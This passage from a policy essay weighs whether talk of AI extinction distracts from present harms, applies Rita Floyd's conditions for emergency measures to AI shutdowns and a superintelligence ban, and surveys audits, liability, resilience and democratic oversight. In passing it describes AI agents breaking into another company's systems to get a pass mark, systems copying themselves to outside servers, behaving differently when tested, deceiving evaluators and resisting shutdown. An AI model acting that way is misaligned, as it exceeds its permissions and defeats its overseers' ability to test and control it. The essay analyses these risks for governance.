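That comparison shows how much the argument depends on the size of the risk. A hospital that moves nurses from its clinics to an epidemic ward leaves clinic patients with less care, but whether that is a mistake depends on how serious the epidemic is. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is about as likely as a large asteroid strike will think most of the attention it gets is wasted. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's or Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may think it deserves more attention, even if other problems then get less.

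The argument also relies on the assumption that attention to extinction would otherwise go to present harms. A person who reads an article about extinction might have read about football instead, or might go on to read about biased algorithms.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. They ask whether each effect has occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

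They find little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and they usually play down risks. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he complained that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

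Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some real trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritise removing biased and abusive material from training data, while someone worried about a machine takeover might think this useless.

Their analysis gives stronger grounds for calling the critics' case unproven than for calling it false. It also contains little about the most plausible part of the Noema essay, which is how limited attention works inside a ministry or a foundation.

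### Do frightening headlines make people care less about bias?

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone constant while the content varied. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate dangers, and a third five about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing.

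Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | February: 3,000 Americans | May: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
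| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Of the results in the table, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant.

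The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. Judging by the June figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small loss of concern is possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

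An online commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich summary, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. The ratings in the table are also independent of one another, so a participant could worry more about everything, whereas a minister with time for one AI bill can't give every issue more attention. A review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise notes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open the effects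 on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between short messages about AI, to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 and used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

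Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is relative, so the existential messages may still have moved some people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and three better messages about extinction might have raised the average for existential risk. The test also predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the public warnings by Anthropic's researchers in 2026, which may have made the danger seem less abstract. Still, the result is notable because Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand action on it, yet they recommend campaigning on jobs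 and children instead.

If talk of extinction moves people so little, it probably isn't distracting the public from concerns about jobs. But the distraction argument is also about officials and funders, and a message that fails with voters can still take up ministers' time. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely decide policy on subjects the public doesn't consider important. In 2023, existential risk from AI came up in the White House and Downing Street and led to a summit. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

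### News, money and laws

Researchers have to count what editors print, what foundations fund and what legislatures discuss, because survey experiments can't measure these things. They have counted news and laws much more thoroughly than funding.

Extinction does not appear to dominate news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to list the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the six kinds of risk they identified, societal risks were the most prominent and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The sample excludes most articles behind paywalls, so it may not reflect the newspapers that officials read.

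The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In the United States, 20% of the articles covered failures of AI safety, a category that includes both ordinary malfunctions and extinction, while 37% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm. Within the safety category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mainly about unreliable systems, and right-leaning ones mainly about mass harm or extinction. How much attention extinction seems to get may therefore depend on which newspaper a person reads.

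Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers and found that from 2022 onwards, a period that includes the extinction statement, the pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American daily newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

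These studies undermine the claim that extinction takes up a large share of the news, but they can't show what editors would have printed instead. Even a few articles about extinction could have displaced some about discrimination.

The evidence on funding is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that funders had continued to support organisations working on AI ethics. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

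Funding for work on present harms did not suddenly collapse, but foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and a few examples can't show what they would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. The claim that talk of extinction diverts research money is untested, because there appears to be no comprehensive record of spending on present harms and on existential risk.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It used an AI model to record which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described measures against them in detail. The table shows the results for seven of these risks.

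| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
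| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

The sixth row is closest to the argument about misaligned AI, and federal documents mentioned privacy almost five times as often. Critics are right that workers got little attention, but AI with its own goals got hardly any more, so it is unlikely to be the reason. Security weaknesses and competitive pressure, which 251 documents mentioned, got far more attention.

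The count covers the six years as a whole, so it can't show whether documents on discrimination became rarer after 2023. It also leaves out general laws that apply to AI, such as those on civil rights. The number of documents is a poor measure of time spent, since one hearing on extinction might take up more of a committee's time than ten bills that nobody debates. The count also stops before the kill-switch bills and the alarm in Congress in 2026. If extinction has begun to displace other subjects, the effect should appear in that year, but there seems to be no count yet of how Congress divided its time.

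### Rules that serve both concerns, and rules that don't

One reply to the distraction argument is that the same rules can deal with present and future harms. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the public reaction to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. A legislature might respond by requiring independent testing of AI models before release. Testers with a legal right of access could check how a model talks to a desperate child, and also whether it helps with weapons or deceives its evaluators. Trippenbach and colleagues say that audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection can also address both kinds of harm. They concede that legislators might stop at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing about catastrophes.

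*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives another reason to work on both. It argues that the harm AI already does to society can make other existential risks worse. A country flooded with disinformation, for instance, may struggle to agree on how to respond to a pandemic. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating disruptions, and on either view, reducing present harms helps prevent a later catastrophe.

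Whether a law addresses both extinction risk and present harms depends on what it covers. A testing rule that applies only to models costing more than $100 million would not cover a cheap hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified applicants because of their race. Neither would the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which is reserved for catastrophes. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly about this problem. Legislators can solve it by adding a second test for smaller systems used in sensitive decisions.

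The other reply accepts that the two concerns sometimes compete, and that people then have to choose between them. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models, or the data used to train them, for anyone to download. Such limits make sense to someone who fears an AI system that escapes control. But under a ban on open release, researchers would need a company's permission to test its model for racial bias, and small firms would have to rent a model from a large company instead of building on one they had downloaded.

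A government could ease the conflict by giving approved researchers access to restricted models. But someone would have to decide who gets approval, and the small firm would still depend on the large one. More attention or a larger budget wouldn't remove this disagreement, because a developer can't both publish a model and withhold it.

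## When emergency measures would be justified, and what ordinary regulation can do

A ban on open release overrides people who would rather accept the risk, and an emergency decree may override many more. Overriding them is sometimes justified, but securitisation theory has no standard for deciding when. The political scientist Rita Floyd has tried to supply one.

### Eleven conditions

Floyd borrows from the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when a country may go to war, how it should fight and how it should make peace. She thinks similar tests suit war and emergency government because both do harm that reasonable people would normally refuse to accept. Her *Symposium introduction* summarises the eleven conditions set out in her 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*.

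| Stage | Condition | What Floyd requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real danger is sufficiently likely to destroy a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals, or to change their essential character |
| Starting | Just referent | Whatever needs protection meets basic human needs. People always qualify, but a state must also respect the needs of outsiders |
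| Starting | Right intention | Those who declare the emergency sincerely mean to protect what they say they are protecting |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from the stated danger counts as good |
| Starting | Chance of success | Emergency measures have a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than less harmful alternatives |
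| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures suit the danger and aim only at it |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work, aim to do the least harm possible, and harm what they protect less than giving them up would |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Officials respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just emergency ends once the danger, and any related new one, is over. An unjust one ends at once |
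| Ending | Action | The government ideally announces the end, and drops the emergency language and measures immediately |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The government repairs the damage, so that the emergency does not start again |

Floyd uses "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does. A plot to turn one democracy into a dictatorship counts because it threatens the country's essential character, even though humanity would survive and the country might recover. An AI system therefore wouldn't have to endanger the whole species to give a government just reason to act.

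Floyd departs from the Copenhagen School in requiring a real danger. She agrees that people construct security issues by talking about them and persuading one another, but she denies that persuasion can justify breaking the normal rules. For example, the House of Commons vote on Iraq completed a securitisation but did not make it just.

Floyd calls a danger real if the available evidence supports it, even if it later turns out not to exist. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of a later book, she reasons that people can know all the relevant facts only in hindsight, if ever, so a government that waited for them could act only after the event. But officials are to blame if they don't gather evidence properly. On this view, the absence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq doesn't settle whether the war was justified. The answer would depend on what the evidence supported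 in March 2003 and how hard Blair's government had tested it.

Meeting the starting conditions permits emergency measures but does not require them. Floyd argues that they become a duty only once less harmful measures have had a fair trial and failed. The trial must last long enough for failure to become clear, which might take days or weeks for a dengue outbreak and 18 months or more for cuts in carbon emissions. She makes an exception where the evidence is already sufficient. For example, a government need not try diplomacy when ballistic missiles are on their way.

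Officials may not consult such a list in a crisis. The criminologist Ian Loader, one of Floyd's critics in the symposium, doubts that they would have time, and points out that governments often deny they are declaring an emergency while they do it. Floyd replies that in Britain a fortnight passed between when Boris Johnson first asked people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. She also hopes that her conditions will work like the laws of war, which governments often break but critics can still use to hold them to account.

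### A shutdown, a ban and permanent surveillance

Suppose an AI system has got into the controls of a national power grid, and a minister orders its developer to switch it off for a week. The order has a just reason if investigators have good evidence that the system could cause a blackout and kill many people. It may still fail the other tests. Disconnecting the grid's controls from the internet might work just as well and do less harm. Hospitals may also rely on the AI system, so the harm to their patients has to be weighed. The order also fails if the minister's real purpose is to silence a company that has criticised the government. Floyd ties the end of an emergency to the end of the danger rather than to a fixed date, but a one-week limit would still help, because officials who wanted another week would have to show that the danger remained.

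The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met Floyd's first condition, since the agents were trying to get a pass mark and threatened nobody's survival. A government could still have been justified in stopping them, because the conditions apply only to measures that people would find unacceptable in normal times. Making a company stop its software from breaking into another company's computers is an ordinary measure, like grounding a faulty aircraft.

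The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence depends on disputed facts at almost every step. People who accept Evan Hubinger's estimate will see a just reason for a ban, while those who agree with El Louadi won't. Floyd judges the chance of success mainly by comparison, so supporters don't have to show that a ban would probably work. A ban with a 30% chance of preventing catastrophe could meet this condition if ordinary regulation had a 10% chance, but not if regulation had a 40% chance. A ban might do worse than regulation if it drove research into secret military programmes. Under the proportionality condition, opponents may count delays to new medicines, but supporters may not count the jobs a ban would save, because saving jobs is not the ban's stated purpose.

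Enforcement could be unjust even if the ban were justified. Bombing a data centre in a country that refused to join would kill people and might start a war between nuclear powers. A ban with no provision for ending it also conflicts with Floyd's timing condition, unless the danger can never pass. MIRI's draft agreement has the right form, because the halt would last until development could proceed safely. But that provision would work only if somebody could recognise when development had become safe and was willing to say so.

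Paul Roe, who also replied to Floyd in the symposium, would question whether such a ban was emergency politics. For him, securitisation concerns how governments decide, quickly and in silence, whereas Floyd looks at what they then do to people. If a hundred parliaments debated a treaty for two years and then ratified it, Roe could call the process normal even if the treaty permitted force, while Floyd could call the result extraordinary. Both points matter, because open debate would give a ban much better authority than a decree, but an air strike to enforce it would be just as lethal.

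Permanent surveillance of everyone is clearly unjustified as long as governments can inspect data centres instead. *Just Conduct in Securitization* (Floyd, 2019) also rules out measures that are out of proportion to the threat or aimed at another issue. Cameras monitoring everyone to catch a few AI developers would record affairs, tax evasion and political meetings, and officials would be tempted to use the recordings.

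The case is harder in the world that Bostrom imagined, where anybody could destroy a city with household materials. The danger there would never pass, so the timing condition would never require the surveillance to stop. Whether the surveillance was justified would then depend on the referent object. It might be justified if the government wanted to protect individual lives, but if the government wanted to protect a free society, surveillance might damage that society more than the danger would, and so fail the condition of necessity. Since the people who declare an emergency also say what it is for, they could choose the referent object that gives them the most freedom to act. Floyd's conditions would still oblige them to be sincere and to respect some human rights, but would give people little protection against a government that watches everyone.

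### When the danger is only probable

Much depends on what Floyd means by "a sufficiently high probability". If the threshold were 20% whatever the stakes, a 25% chance of a coup in one country would justify emergency measures but a 10% chance of human extinction would not, although far more lives would be at stake. If the threshold fell as the stakes rose, the 10% chance of extinction would justify them, but so might a one-in-a-billion chance, and the puzzle about fanaticism would return.

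It seems more sensible to let the threshold depend on the measure, and Floyd's proportionality condition already does this in part. Suppose that shutting down an AI system for a week would cause 50 deaths by disrupting hospitals, and that leaving it running carries a 1% chance of a blackout that kills 100,000 people. An order to shut it down would save 1,000 lives on average, so it is proportionate even though the blackout will probably never happen. Now suppose a ban would lead to 20 million deaths over the years by slowing medical research. If it cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million people now alive, on average, but if it cuts the risk by a tenth of a point, it saves only 8 million and does more harm than good. Whether the ban is proportionate therefore depends on how far it would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself.

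A probability of catastrophe too low to justify emergency measures may still justify milder ones. Refusing to approve an experiment, for example, takes much less away from people than suspending their rights does. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the American particle collider RHIC, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. It favours stricter limits for global catastrophes than the one-in-a-million bounds widely used elsewhere, such as in nuclear waste guidelines, and accepts that these limits might delay or rule out some experiments.

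In a 2022 thesis, Rataj objects that Floyd underrates how hard it is to establish that a threat is real, because judgements about a rival's capabilities and intentions are so uncertain. This is even harder with advanced AI, since a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a government can't tell whether Floyd's first condition holds, it has a strong reason to adopt rules that would produce better evidence, most of which are fairly routine.

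### Audits, reports, liability and margins

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that many proposals for governing AI don't require securitisation. Biden's executive order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers have long accepted similar duties. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitisation would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

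In an audit, outsiders check a developer's claims. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have the government assign independent testers, so a company could not pick a lenient one. The testers would examine a model before its release and before broad use inside the company. Testing before internal use matters because most of the agents in the July break-in ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

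A regulator that collects incident reports can see patterns that no single company can. If three companies each find that an AI agent has copied itself to an outside server, each may think it was a one-off, but a regulator with all three reports will suspect a common cause. Reporting fails if companies expect to be punished for reporting honestly, or if they alone decide what counts as an incident.

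Liability makes companies pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it without regulators having to tell them how. Under the Beyer–Jacobs bill, developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. Courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury when a customer has modified a model and a criminal has then misused it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against larger disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

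A safety margin is the gap between what a system can bear and what people ask of it. An engineer might design a lift for ten people to hold the weight of fifty, in case the steel is weaker than it looks. A regulator could likewise stop developers well short of the point where tests suggest a model becomes dangerous. Engineers can calculate a margin for steel because they know how steel breaks, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so a regulator would have to guess how large to make it. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which Kornbluh also describes, would give technical, defence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and the safeguards for each level.

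People can support all of these measures without believing that AI might kill everyone. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who came to the field by other routes, mislead the public about what the field covers, and turn people who reject the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

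To find out what the field works on, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed citations from 11 influential papers. This produced almost 2,800 papers, of which they kept 383. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by corrupted or unusual data. Papers about systems that nobody could properly monitor were also common. Much of this work continues older kinds of engineering. Research on keeping a learning machine within set limits extends control theory, which engineers use to keep aircraft and chemical plants stable. Research on classifiers that handle bad data resembles reliability engineering, and research on deliberate attempts to fool a model belongs with computer security.

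The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research doesn't depend on fears of extinction. It is weaker evidence about what most safety researchers care about, because the search partly determined the result. One of the main search terms was "robust", a word statisticians often use when writing about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, which is where much work on existential risk appears, and their search ended in November 2023. The rarest of the eight types was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine will let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. Older engineering has least to offer on these problems because the things it dealt with, such as bridges, couldn't resist being shut down.

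### Preparing for harm instead of preventing access

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend putting much more effort into resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building better browsers and operating systems, and repairing their programs faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years and have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was rough at first, when 15-year-olds could knock leading websites offline.

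They would treat biological weapons the same way. A terrorist who learned from AI how to make a virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps whether the customer learned the method from AI or from a textbook.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is brittle because it depends on a single barrier. A leaked model, or a cheaper way to train one, would defeat it, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that tried to maintain the barrier would need more and more power, perhaps over which models people may publish and where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into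 a programmer who had released some. Officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal procedure. This test works well for misuse, where a limit on the developer burdens one party for another's crimes, but less well for misalignment. If a system escapes its developer's control and does damage, the developer is the party most responsible, so a rule that binds the developer is closer to an ordinary safety rule.

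*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same two writers published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts resilience measures into four groups. They expect three of these to help whatever AI becomes. These three are strengthening foundations of democracy such as a free press, building expertise and transparency, and preparing specific defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes open release of models, competition between developers and a variety of regulators. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But openly released models can't be recalled, so a decision to reverse that policy might come too late.

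They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban based on a contested forecast. But developers also rely on a contested forecast, that the technology will be safe enough. Building it exposes people who reasonably reject that forecast to a danger they never accepted, so the principle gives developers no special right to take that risk.

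In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to develop this approach. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They also want serious reform of existing institutions, and describe alignment as only one of a broad set of defences, in which resilience "must become central".

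Resilience is compatible with talk of national security. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, presents resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national strategy. That framing may help with a problem Kapoor and Narayanan identify, which is that resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to act, whereas a president can restrict one AI company with a signature.

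### The need for a second chance

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) replies in the rest of its title that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Audits, liability and repairs improve through experience. Suppose regulators need three serious accidents before they get the rules right. If each accident has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, the total risk is about 3%, and if each has a 30% chance, the total is about 66%.

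So the disagreement is largely about whether smaller failures will come first and whether people will learn from them. Better defences would also hinder a misaligned system that was trying to gain power, though perhaps not one much cleverer than people, so "meaningless" is too strong. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

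Events in 2026 support both sides. The July break-in was the kind of small, early failure that trial and error requires. But slow regulation is a sensible plan only if legislators eventually regulate, and Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by the start of December. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that decision-makers often fail to respond properly before a disaster and may treat AI as a normal technology.

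LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests keeping options open as a middle course for people who are deeply uncertain. A government that trains inspectors, collects incident reports and learns where the large data centres are could tighten its rules quickly if the danger grew, or relax them if it faded. Knowledge and trained staff are useful to any later government, but a ready-made shutdown power is a riskier option to hold because it could also be used in a coup.

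### Who should decide

Floyd's conditions do not limit who may declare an emergency. She left out the traditional requirement of a legitimate authority because groups other than states can securitise too, and she does not require the audience's consent. An engineer who secretly disabled an employer's data centre could therefore satisfy her conditions if the evidence of danger was good enough. Many people overrate the evidence for their sincere beliefs, which is a good reason to add a rule about who decides.

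In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, argued that the field of existential risk was too small and uniform for the influence it sought. They said its leading framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, relied on moral views that most people don't share. Under this framework, a future in which people live contentedly for a million years but never develop very advanced technology counts as a catastrophe. They warned that such assumptions were especially vulnerable to securitisation and misuse, because the larger the future at stake, the more a government could excuse as protecting it.

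Cremer and Kemp wanted research on extinction to continue, but proposed separating the study of how it might happen from arguments about which futures are worth having. Someone could then investigate dangerous viruses without first accepting a theory of what humanity's future should be. They also wanted the field to borrow methods from established kinds of risk assessment, include a wider range of people, and submit its policy recommendations to democratic judgement. Cremer later wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, partly because they feared upsetting funders. If accurate, this supports the charge of uniformity.

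Ten experts who have read the same books and work for the same few donors can still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten who reached the same view separately.

The American polls of 2026 give little reason to expect wider public participation to produce milder policies. Critics who oppose strict control of AI but also want the public to decide may have to choose between the two.

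The strongest objection to public deliberation is that some decisions can't wait for it. If an AI system is copying itself between data centres, there isn't time for a citizens' panel to spend three weekends hearing witnesses. Some of the evidence also has to stay secret, because publishing an unrepaired flaw in a power grid would show attackers where to strike.

Kornbluh wants to make democratic control faster. She thinks the old American method, in which Congress writes a vague law and an expert agency fills in the details, was already failing, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened it further. The president may now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into the law, with firm deadlines for the agency and default rules that take effect automatically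 if it misses them. Congress once did this for hazardous waste. Companies would then gain little by delaying the agency, if the default rule were stricter than the one they hoped to get. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the rules if federal officials would not.

Kornbluh writes that "the AI emergency is upon us", but most of her remedies are ordinary laws. They would shorten rule-making from years to months, which is still too slow for a system that is spreading by the hour. A legislature can prepare for that case by deciding in advance, after public hearings or a citizens' assembly, how much risk is acceptable, what evidence justifies a shutdown and what officials may never do. During an incident, an official would decide only whether the evidence met the standard, and a judge would review the order within days. Chauncey Starr wanted a similar division of work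 between society and its experts.

Secrecy can be limited in a similar way, because very little about a shutdown needs to stay secret for years. A judge and a few legislators with security clearance could see the technical details immediately. The public could see the reasons for the order immediately too, and the rest after engineers had repaired the flaw.

These arrangements work inside a country that has elections and independent courts. A worldwide ban would affect billions of people who have no vote in the United States and no free vote in China. A citizens' assembly drawn from every continent could advise on the ban but could not make either government obey. But the two governments could give countries without advanced AI laboratories a share of the votes on when the ban should end. Those countries would face the same danger if the ban ended too early and lose the same benefits if it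 lasted too long, but would have no lead in AI to protect.
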